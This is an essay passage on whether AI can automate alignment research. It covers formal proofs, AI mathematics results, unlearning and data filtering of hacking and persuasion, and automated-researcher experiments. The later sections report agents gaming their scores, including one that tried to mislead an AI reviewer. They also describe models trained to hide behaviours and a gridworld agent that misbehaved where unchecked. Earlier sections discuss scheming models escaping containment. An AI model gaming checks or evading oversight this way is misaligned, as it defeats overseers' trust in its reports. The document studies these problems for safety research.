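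Carlsmith appears to have replied that this does take conceptual thinking, but that a laboratory could probably test the explanation once somebody had proposed it. On this view, whether AI can automate a kind of research depends more on the tools for checking ideas than on the kind of thought that produces them. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. Much of alignment research may be like this, in which case AI should be able to automate it at about the same time as biology or physics. The rest is closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future, where neither experiments nor proofs help much and people have a poorer record of telling good work from bad.

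### Why a perfect theorem prover would not be enough

Even the best theorem prover needs a formal statement to prove, and alignment still lacks one. With such a statement, software can check a proof, as happened with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library, at a time when nobody had a proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that it ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Two independently written kernels accepted it in checks that finished the next day. Five days after the announcement, another group at Anthropic posted a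 version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

No person fully understands the proof yet, but mathematicians can accept it because they only have to read the short statement of what it proves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Lean can confirm the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. That comparison was easy here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

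An attempt to write a similar statement for alignment soon runs into trouble. Let *M* be a network with fixed weights, let *X* be the set of all inputs it could receive, and let *H*(*y*) equal 1 if the output *y* would cause serious harm and 0 otherwise. The theorem to prove would be

for every *x* in *X*, *H*(*M*(*x*)) = 0.

The developer has an exact description of *M*, because the weights are a list of numbers, and *X* could be every text up to a certain length. But nobody can write down *H*, because whether an output causes harm depends on who reads it, what they do next and how the rest of the world responds.

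A formal substitute for *H* could be worse than none. Suppose a developer sets *H* to 1 whenever an operator presses a button to complain. An AI that always kept operators away from the button would satisfy the theorem, and Lean would accept the proof. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by proving theorems about idealised agents, whose goals and choices they define mathematically. But they then have to make another fuzzy judgement, about whether a real network is close enough to the ideal for the theorem to apply.

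An AI could suggest formal statements itself, but people would have to decide whether the formulas mean what they want. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily a formal version can differ from the written original. They gave a chatbot a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the proof, even though the argument it was meant to translate was wrong.

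They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, announced in September 2026. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives (measures of how quickly a function changes), while the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves something weaker. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

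Bastounis and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Particular statements can still be translated faithfully, as the Riemann statement shows, but mathematicians had agreed on what that sentence meant for more than 160 years. The case that an AI is safe is a long argument in ordinary language, and its main terms have no agreed meaning. If developers attached a machine-checked proof to such an argument, they would know that some theorem was true, but they might not know whether the argument was sound.

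### The mathematics of 2026

These results came from general-purpose models rather than narrow provers. Claude is a general-purpose model, and OpenAI credits its own results to an "internal frontier model", a term companies use for their most capable general systems. OpenAI widened its mathematics tests because its models had reached the top of its existing benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI gave the new model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

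The success rate was lower than the number of manuscripts suggests. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model attempted, which is still a very large number of open problems for one system. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

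Only 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes an error in a plus or minus sign that invalidated one manuscript and the construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

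Mathematicians had not checked the whole collection by late November. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. A checker can check 17 million lines in a day, while people had spent weeks sorting through a few hundred ordinary papers without finishing, and most alignment research looks more like those papers.

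Some of the questions in the collection were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suspected the model had chosen its own problems. OpenAI didn't answer a magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the fuzzy work of deciding what to study, though in a field where a proof can later show that the question had an answer.

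A later result shows how much people can now rely on a checker. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether equations that physicists use every day have a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they "do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof. A committee judging a proposed solution to alignment would have no problem statement to compare it with.

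### Did narrow systems lose, or did companies build something else?

Mathematics suits narrow AI systems better than almost any other subject, and DeepMind's result at the 2024 Olympiad gave them a head start. Specialised companies followed, and a timeline from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, lists Harmonic's system Aristotle and the launch of Axiom in October 2025. If general models still solved the most famous problems, a narrow system seems unlikely to do better in alignment, which suits it much less.

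Broad knowledge may have directly helped the general models. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that the physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. To use such work, a system has to read papers written for human readers, often in a different field. But the knowledge that helped was within mathematics and physics, and neither proof obviously required knowing how to deceive a guard or break into a computer.

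The results are also poor evidence about what a narrow system could have done. AI companies spend most of their money on the general models they sell, so those models had far more computing power than narrow ones. A fair comparison would train one system only on mathematics and another on everything, with the same resources, and give both the same open problems. None of the 2026 announcements includes such a comparison. Edward Witten, who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban would probably have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem needed more skilled work of a known kind, which a specialised system might also have supplied.

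So AI's mathematical results in 2026 are only weak evidence against narrow systems in principle. They are better evidence about which systems developers will have. When developers want help with alignment, the best AI system available for mathematics will probably be a general model with many other abilities, unless somebody pays to build a narrow one.

The difference between a general model and a narrow one may matter less when a program can check the answer. Developers can let a general model return only a Lean file and run that file through a proof checker without reading anything else. They can then accept the proof without trusting the model's motives, and the model has little chance to influence them, though they would still have to secure the computers it runs on. But no checker can determine whether a test result will hold for a stronger system. Developers who ask a model that question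 have to read its reasons and decide whether they are convinced, which gives a persuasive model an opportunity to mislead them.

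## Can persuasion, hacking and strategic skill be removed from a research assistant?

If the best AI available for alignment research is a general model, developers could try to remove its dangerous skills, aiming for something like System A in the earlier table, which was strong at alignment research but weak at hacking and persuasion. This would raise the danger threshold *D*, because a model without those skills could be more capable overall before containment became unreliable. It helps only if the skills are really gone and the research ability remains.

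### Blocking a skill and removing it

Companies usually block a dangerous skill instead of removing it, which leaves the skill in the model's weights. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests. A company can also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, or give the full model only to approved customers. For example, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards.

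Blocking works best against a user who wants help with a crime. Containment has to guard against the model itself, and a scheming model could refuse every hacking request from its users and still use its hacking skill to escape. Screening programs don't depend on the model's motives, but they have to recognise attacks that the model may have disguised. Removing the skill avoids both problems, because a model can't use a skill it lacks, whatever its aims.

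It is hard to tell a missing skill from a hidden one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two gave nearly identical results in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the English-only model learned it much more slowly. Researchers therefore test whether a skill is gone by training the model on the missing topic and measuring how soon it catches up with a model that never lost it.

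### Leaving the topic out of training

The most direct method is never to teach the model the topic. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered the training text in stages:

- A program searched each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the text.
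- A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain dangerous biology.
- The researchers discarded documents that scored above a set level and trained a new model from the beginning on what was left.

In their strictest version, they skipped the second stage and discarded everything the blocklist caught, about 8% to 9% of the documents.

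O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, which experts wrote to come close to dangerous knowledge without revealing it. The version now in use has about 3,700, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Guessing gives a score of 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

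On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. That is over ten times what models protected only after training could withstand.

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text, so Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from a model and keep biology by filtering out individual tokens (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*). Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents instead, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about one 30th of the computing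 power. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, got slightly worse at biology and showed no loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models got larger, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

A filter can only remove what it detects. Rathi and Radford point out that their filter looks for text about medicine, although the aim is to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. They give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from short phrases quoted in English documents. A model might similarly learn a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming advice that never mentions it.

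### Unlearning after training

Developers who already have a trained model can fine-tune it to lose a topic, which is called unlearning. The method that Li and colleagues published with their benchmark works on the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads:

- They tell the model that it is a novice at some topic, such as breaking into computer systems, and record its activations.
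- They tell it that it is an expert and record them again. The difference gives a direction from expert to novice.
- They fine-tune the model so that dangerous text produces activations shifted in that direction.
- At the same time, they penalise any change in its activations on ordinary text.

In a model with 7 billion weights, scores fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the hacking questions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU score of a model with 34 billion weights fell slightly more, from 72.9% to 69.0%. But the smaller model also lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, which people need for defence as well as attack.

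At first the knowledge seemed to be gone. Li and colleagues used a program that searches for prompts a model will answer. It got the original 34-billion-parameter model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had got only gibberish from the unlearned model.

Further training was much more effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared several methods of removing biology from a 254-million-weight model they had trained on Wikipedia. One was RMU, a later form of the same unlearning technique, which shifts activations in a random direction. The researchers then trained each model on biology until it matched one that had never lost the subject.

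| How they removed biology | Training steps to catch up | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Confining biology to weights that they later deleted | 350 | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford found that, after unlearning with RMU, a model with 1.8 billion weights needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover medical knowledge as a model trained with the medical tokens removed. The gap was narrower in smaller models.

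Even unrelated training can undo this kind of protection. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a network's activations on dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Developers who kept updating a research assistant could accidentally bring back a skill.

### Confining a skill to weights that can be deleted

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight, so a skill is spread through the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) reserves part of the network for an unwanted topic. Training on text about that topic changes only the reserved weights, which the developers delete after training.

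This method can tolerate some mistakes in labelling because, once the reserved part has started to specialise, it does most of the learning from dangerous text that nobody has labelled. Shilov and colleagues tested an improved version by removing Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million weights. When they left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the rest of the network learned only as much as it would have from 2% or less of the unlabelled text. With ordinary filtering, it would have learned from all of the unlabelled text.

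The original experiment shows why deletion needs care. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and used just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to decide what the reserved part should learn. They measured the results by loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. Deleting the reserved weights initially raised the loss by 1.69 on dangerous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then let it relearn from two biology documents. The model regained much of its ability to predict biology text, but its loss there was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. An increase of 0.18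 means that the model typically gave the right token about 17% less probability than before the deletion.

The improved version did better in the Wikipedia experiment, where it resisted relearning as well as strict filtering did. It needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general knowledge. It also gives developers two models from a single training run, one with knowledge of the topic and one without.

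### Copying a cleaned model into a new one

Lee and colleagues first make a network unlearn a topic, then distil it, which means training a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce its outputs. The old network may still contain traces of the topic that don't show in its outputs. Because the new network learns only from those outputs, it has little opportunity to copy the traces.

Training a new network costs a great deal, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. If *θ* stands for the old weights and *N* for random numbers, the damaged weights are

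*θ*′ = (1 − *α*)*θ* + *αβN*.

A larger *α* erases more of the old network, which then takes longer to repair, while *β* sets the amount of random noise. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered text. It used 60% to 80% as much computing power as training that model and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

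Those results came from small models built for the experiment. The researchers also tried Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and shrank every weight by a quarter before repairing it. It was then slower to relearn the biology and hacking questions, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired it with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount it was originally trained on. A company could afford much more, but nobody knows how much of the loss that would recover.

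### From facts to skills

Most of these experiments remove facts, but a person with few facts can still be dangerous. Someone who has never read about locks might work out how to open one by taking it apart. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score on their questions may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps for making a weapon.

In the clearest experiment on removing a skill, Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model that could also add and subtract. After their best unlearning method, the model solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After distillation, it was slow to relearn the missing operations. This shows that developers can sometimes separate closely related skills, but a more capable model could multiply by repeated addition.

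Cloud and colleagues removed a behaviour from an agent that moved around a grid of 25 squares, one containing a diamond and another a ghost. They wanted it to go only to diamonds, but they could see whether it had reached a diamond or a ghost in only some of the trials, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts they could check and go to nearby ghosts they couldn't. The researchers then used gradient routing to train one part of the network to seek diamonds and another to seek ghosts, and ran the agent with only the diamond part. With 5% of squares open to checking, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking.

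That is a small example of removing behaviour that appears only when nobody is watching, as developers would want to do with scheming. It worked because the two behaviours had obvious labels and the agent could manage without one of them. Scheming, however, may use the same planning ability as the research.

A research assistant can also regain what its developers removed. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passage, but no defence held against further training combined with the passage. An assistant has to read other people's work to do research, and one that runs training experiments might be able to retrain a copy of itself.

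### Hacking and programming

Some hacking knowledge has little to do with alignment research. The benchmark's hacking questions cover tools for breaking into computers and staying hidden afterwards. An assistant that designs and runs training experiments could do without most of this, and developers could try to filter it out as they do with dangerous biology.

The most difficult part of hacking is harder to separate from research skill. Li and colleagues divide an attack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The second stage often takes the most skill and can take years. It requires working out what a program will do with input its author didn't expect, and programmers need the same ability to fix their own mistakes. Alignment researchers use it when they ask why a scoring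 program gave full marks to a wrong answer. An assistant that couldn't find such faults would write unreliable experiments.

While training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model released in April 2026, Anthropic tried to "differentially reduce" its hacking abilities compared with those of Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company had declined to release publicly (Quartz, 2026). Opus 4.7 still improved at software engineering, and The Decoder reports that its score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But its hacking ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, according to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

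If that reading is right, a large general model got better at programming without getting much better at hacking, which is the kind of change the plan needs. It doesn't show that Anthropic's training caused the difference, which would require a comparison with the same model trained without the reductions. The model also remained roughly as capable at hacking as its predecessor. ITPro reports that Anthropic described the reductions as an experiment and also added safeguards to detect and block prohibited or high-risk requests.

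Some alignment work, such as testing containment for weaknesses, requires hacking skill, so developers could keep both the original model and a version with that skill unlearned. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version and approved security professionals the original. An AI company could do something similar internally, running most experiments with the unlearned version and using the original only for security tests, on an isolated machine.

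### Persuasion and systems that never model people

Persuasion is harder to filter because it has no vocabulary of its own. The biology filter could pass more than 90% of documents after a quick search for words like "pathogen", because few documents contain several of them. But people try to persuade one another in advertisements, speeches, novels, product reviews and private letters. Scientists also write papers to convince readers, so a filter strict enough to remove lessons in persuasion might discard much of what the assistant needs for research.

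Even a good filter may give poor results. Some researchers trained models on text filtered to remove insults and other harmful language, then gave them safety training, and found some of them easier to trick into misbehaving than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can show without such knowledge. Persuasion falls somewhere between the two, because it includes techniques that someone could list, but much of it is predicting how a person will react.

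A helpful assistant needs to make the same predictions about its supervisor as a scheming one. It has to guess what a vague instruction means, which result will surprise the supervisor and which explanation the supervisor will understand. If it predicts that the supervisor would object to a plan, it can warn them or change the plan. A scheming assistant could use that prediction to make the plan look harmless.

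Several older proposals would avoid this by building systems that never model people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), partly on the grounds that a person's check of an AI's work is better evidence if the AI hasn't used a model of that person to produce it. In 2020 Evan Hubinger described a version called "STEM AI", which would be trained only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Karnofsky's suggestion of an AI that knows too little psychology to deceive anyone is similar.

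AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, which shows that a system can be very capable without any model of people. But language models learn mainly from human writing, and an AI trained without it could not use the method that made general models capable. Leaving out only the obvious material about people might not be enough, because other text also reveals things about them. Computer programs contain comments for human readers, and even a mathematics paper shows what its author expected other people to find difficult.

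A system of this kind could still prove theorems about idealised agents or look for patterns in a network's weights. It would be much less useful for working out what people intend, which is part of the definition of alignment. If Yudkowsky is right that alignment research requires a detailed understanding of human psychology, these proposals can't produce a complete alignment researcher. They could produce a safer assistant for particular parts of the work.

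Developers could also leave a general model's understanding of people intact and remove what it knows about particular individuals. Filtering should work well on facts about the staff who guard the model, because those facts are precise and appear in few documents. The assistant would then have less information for working out which guard was easiest to manipulate, though it could learn a lot about anyone it talked to regularly.

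### Strategic reasoning

Strategic skill overlaps most directly with alignment research. To design a test for scheming, a researcher has to imagine how a scheming AI would recognise the test and what it would do to pass. An AI that can do this well can also work out how to pass a test it is given. Long-term planning is also hard to remove, because a year of research requires a plan that survives many failed experiments.

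Developers could filter published work on AI deception, containment methods and how companies monitor their models from the training data. This body of text is small and easy to recognise, much like the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Its removal might barely affect an assistant that labels the features inside a network, but an assistant meant to detect scheming would lose the main literature of its field.

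Removing strategic knowledge might also make an assistant worse at recognising danger. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, and the ones trained with medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions more reliably than an unfiltered model. But the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If the same is true of strategy, the assistant might notice something unfamiliar in another AI's records but not be able to tell whether it was a plan to deceive.

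A good researcher could also rediscover what the developers removed. Redwood Research has proposed testing whether an AI can rediscover a year of safety research that was withheld from it. An AI that passed would have shown that it can reconstruct missing ideas in the field, and that field includes ideas about how to evade tests.

Removal would still help the guards, because an AI that has to work out a strategy may leave more evidence than one that already knows it. It might need to write out its reasoning or run trials where people could see it. There are also facts an assistant can't deduce, however good it is at strategy, such as a password, the name of the person on duty tonight or which of its messages someone will read. Developers can keep such facts out of its training data, but they also have to keep them out of everything it reads while it works.

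## What have AI systems contributed to alignment research so far?

By November 2026, AI agents had proposed, run and evaluated alignment experiments with little human help, mostly on problems for which people had already chosen a measure of success. Researchers call such an agent an automated alignment researcher. The work of these agents is the most direct evidence about the research threshold *R*, because if an AI has done a piece of alignment work, *R* for that work can't be higher than the AI's level.

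### Repairing ten measurable faults

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to fix, one at a time. The faults included deception, in which a model under pressure states something it privately knows to be false, and sycophancy, in which it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The faulty models were small, with about 2 to 7 billion weights, and the researchers chose ones with plenty of room for improvement. Work on each fault went as follows:

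- Four agents read published research and wrote a shared survey of it.
- Five others each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
- Another AI checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
- The agent trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.
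- The agents posted their results on a shared forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 on a benchmark closes a quarter of the distance to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions across all *n* benchmarks. It is calculated by multiplying the fractions together and taking the *n*th root, so fractions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.4. If the model's score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by improving one score at the expense of another.

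The agents raised the overall score for all ten faults. For each fault, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark new to the agents, and the gain held when the researchers applied a leading method to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The methods also beat the original models in almost every test with Petri, a program for automated audits like the ones Leike reported. But the repairs were partial, and in comparisons on sycophancy the agents closed between 23% and 29% of the distance to a perfect score.

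The repairs also reduced some general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's score on one of three tests: MMLU, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions. MMLU scores mostly held up. Mathematics scores fell by ten points in the model trained not to exploit flaws in its scoring. IFEval scores fell after the repairs for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed because the test samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain a single drop, but probably not all ten. Following instructions is also part of being aligned, so a method that fixed one fault may have made another worse.

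People chose the faults, wrote the rules and decided how to test whether a repair would generalise. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. This work mattered because when agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods. All of them had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop their own idea, and could use AI only to search for papers and write up the proposal. The researchers implemented the 30 ideas they received and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4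 hours of searching by the agents.

The comparison isn't direct, because the agents saw each score and tried again, while the people submitted their ideas once. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, and a person who had seen that result might have corrected the idea. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise in the scoring, the highest score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the methods' true quality.

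Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Cost is a strong argument for this arrangement, since an agent's language model cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

The agents did about as well when they chose their own direction as when they started from one of the human proposals, with 30 runs of each. But every run also began with the survey of published research, so the agents still had plenty of human ideas to work from. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. When the researchers removed the survey, the share of the distance closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they tried this only once.

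### Training a slightly stronger model

In those experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Aligning a successor would instead require a weaker model to repair a stronger one. Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of this, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early, partly trained version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

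Sonnet 5 could supply training examples but couldn't change the training method. It had to reduce all ten faults together, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used roughly 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public data, and brought the model's alignment score in Petri audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

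This is an early example of one model helping to align a slightly stronger one, but the two scores make the achievement look broader than it is. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was not an independent test here, as it had been in the experiments on small models. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already trained on some data relevant to alignment. Anthropic's full training also has to deal with faults outside these ten. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which could bring the faults back.

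### Learning from a weaker teacher

Several of the same people had already given agents a problem closer to the centre of alignment, which is how people could train an AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a very small language model in place of the human teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and the student had to learn from those judgements, including the mistaken ones. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

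PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score).

The best score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best score is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents made rapid progress on a problem where experienced people had made little in a week. However, the difference doesn't measure how inventive each group could be, because the agents were free to invent methods while the people were improving existing ones.

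The agents' best method carried over to two other kinds of problem, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. Another good method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate in programming.

Wen and colleagues adapted one of the methods to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training system, but the score improved by only half a point, which could have been chance. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes this as the agents' most effective method. However, the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested this way. The researchers suspect they didn't draw out the commercial model's knowledge well enough. They also think agents tend to exploit features of the particular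 models and data they are given.

People supplied the problem, the measure, the data and working versions of the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Without these different starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached nearly three times the human score. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from having people give five agents different directions. The later model may need less help of this kind, but the difference in tasks could also explain the result.

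### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues let their agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and the agents found several ways to exploit this. For the five answers they were least sure of, they changed one answer at a time, resubmitted the whole set and checked whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. In programming, an agent ran the programs to see which ones worked.

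None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the results they caught, but each time they fixed the scoring system, the agents found new tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Chen and colleagues hid the test examples and had an AI check the code before training. A later check using Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer (a few attempts did more than one of these). Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the fault it addressed, and none of the methods the researchers reported was among them.

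The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating. The checker was the same model as the agents, so it might have missed tricks that the agents failed to recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or hide unfavourable runs.

### Looking for hidden faults

Developers also need to find faults that they don't have a benchmark for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent, built on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. An investigation counted as a success if any guess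 was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool raised this to 58%. It had a second AI write many different pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, outside the usual chat format, and showed the agent all the results.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It did much worse on models that had learned from examples, and the tool gave almost no advantage on those that had also received the stronger training against confessing.

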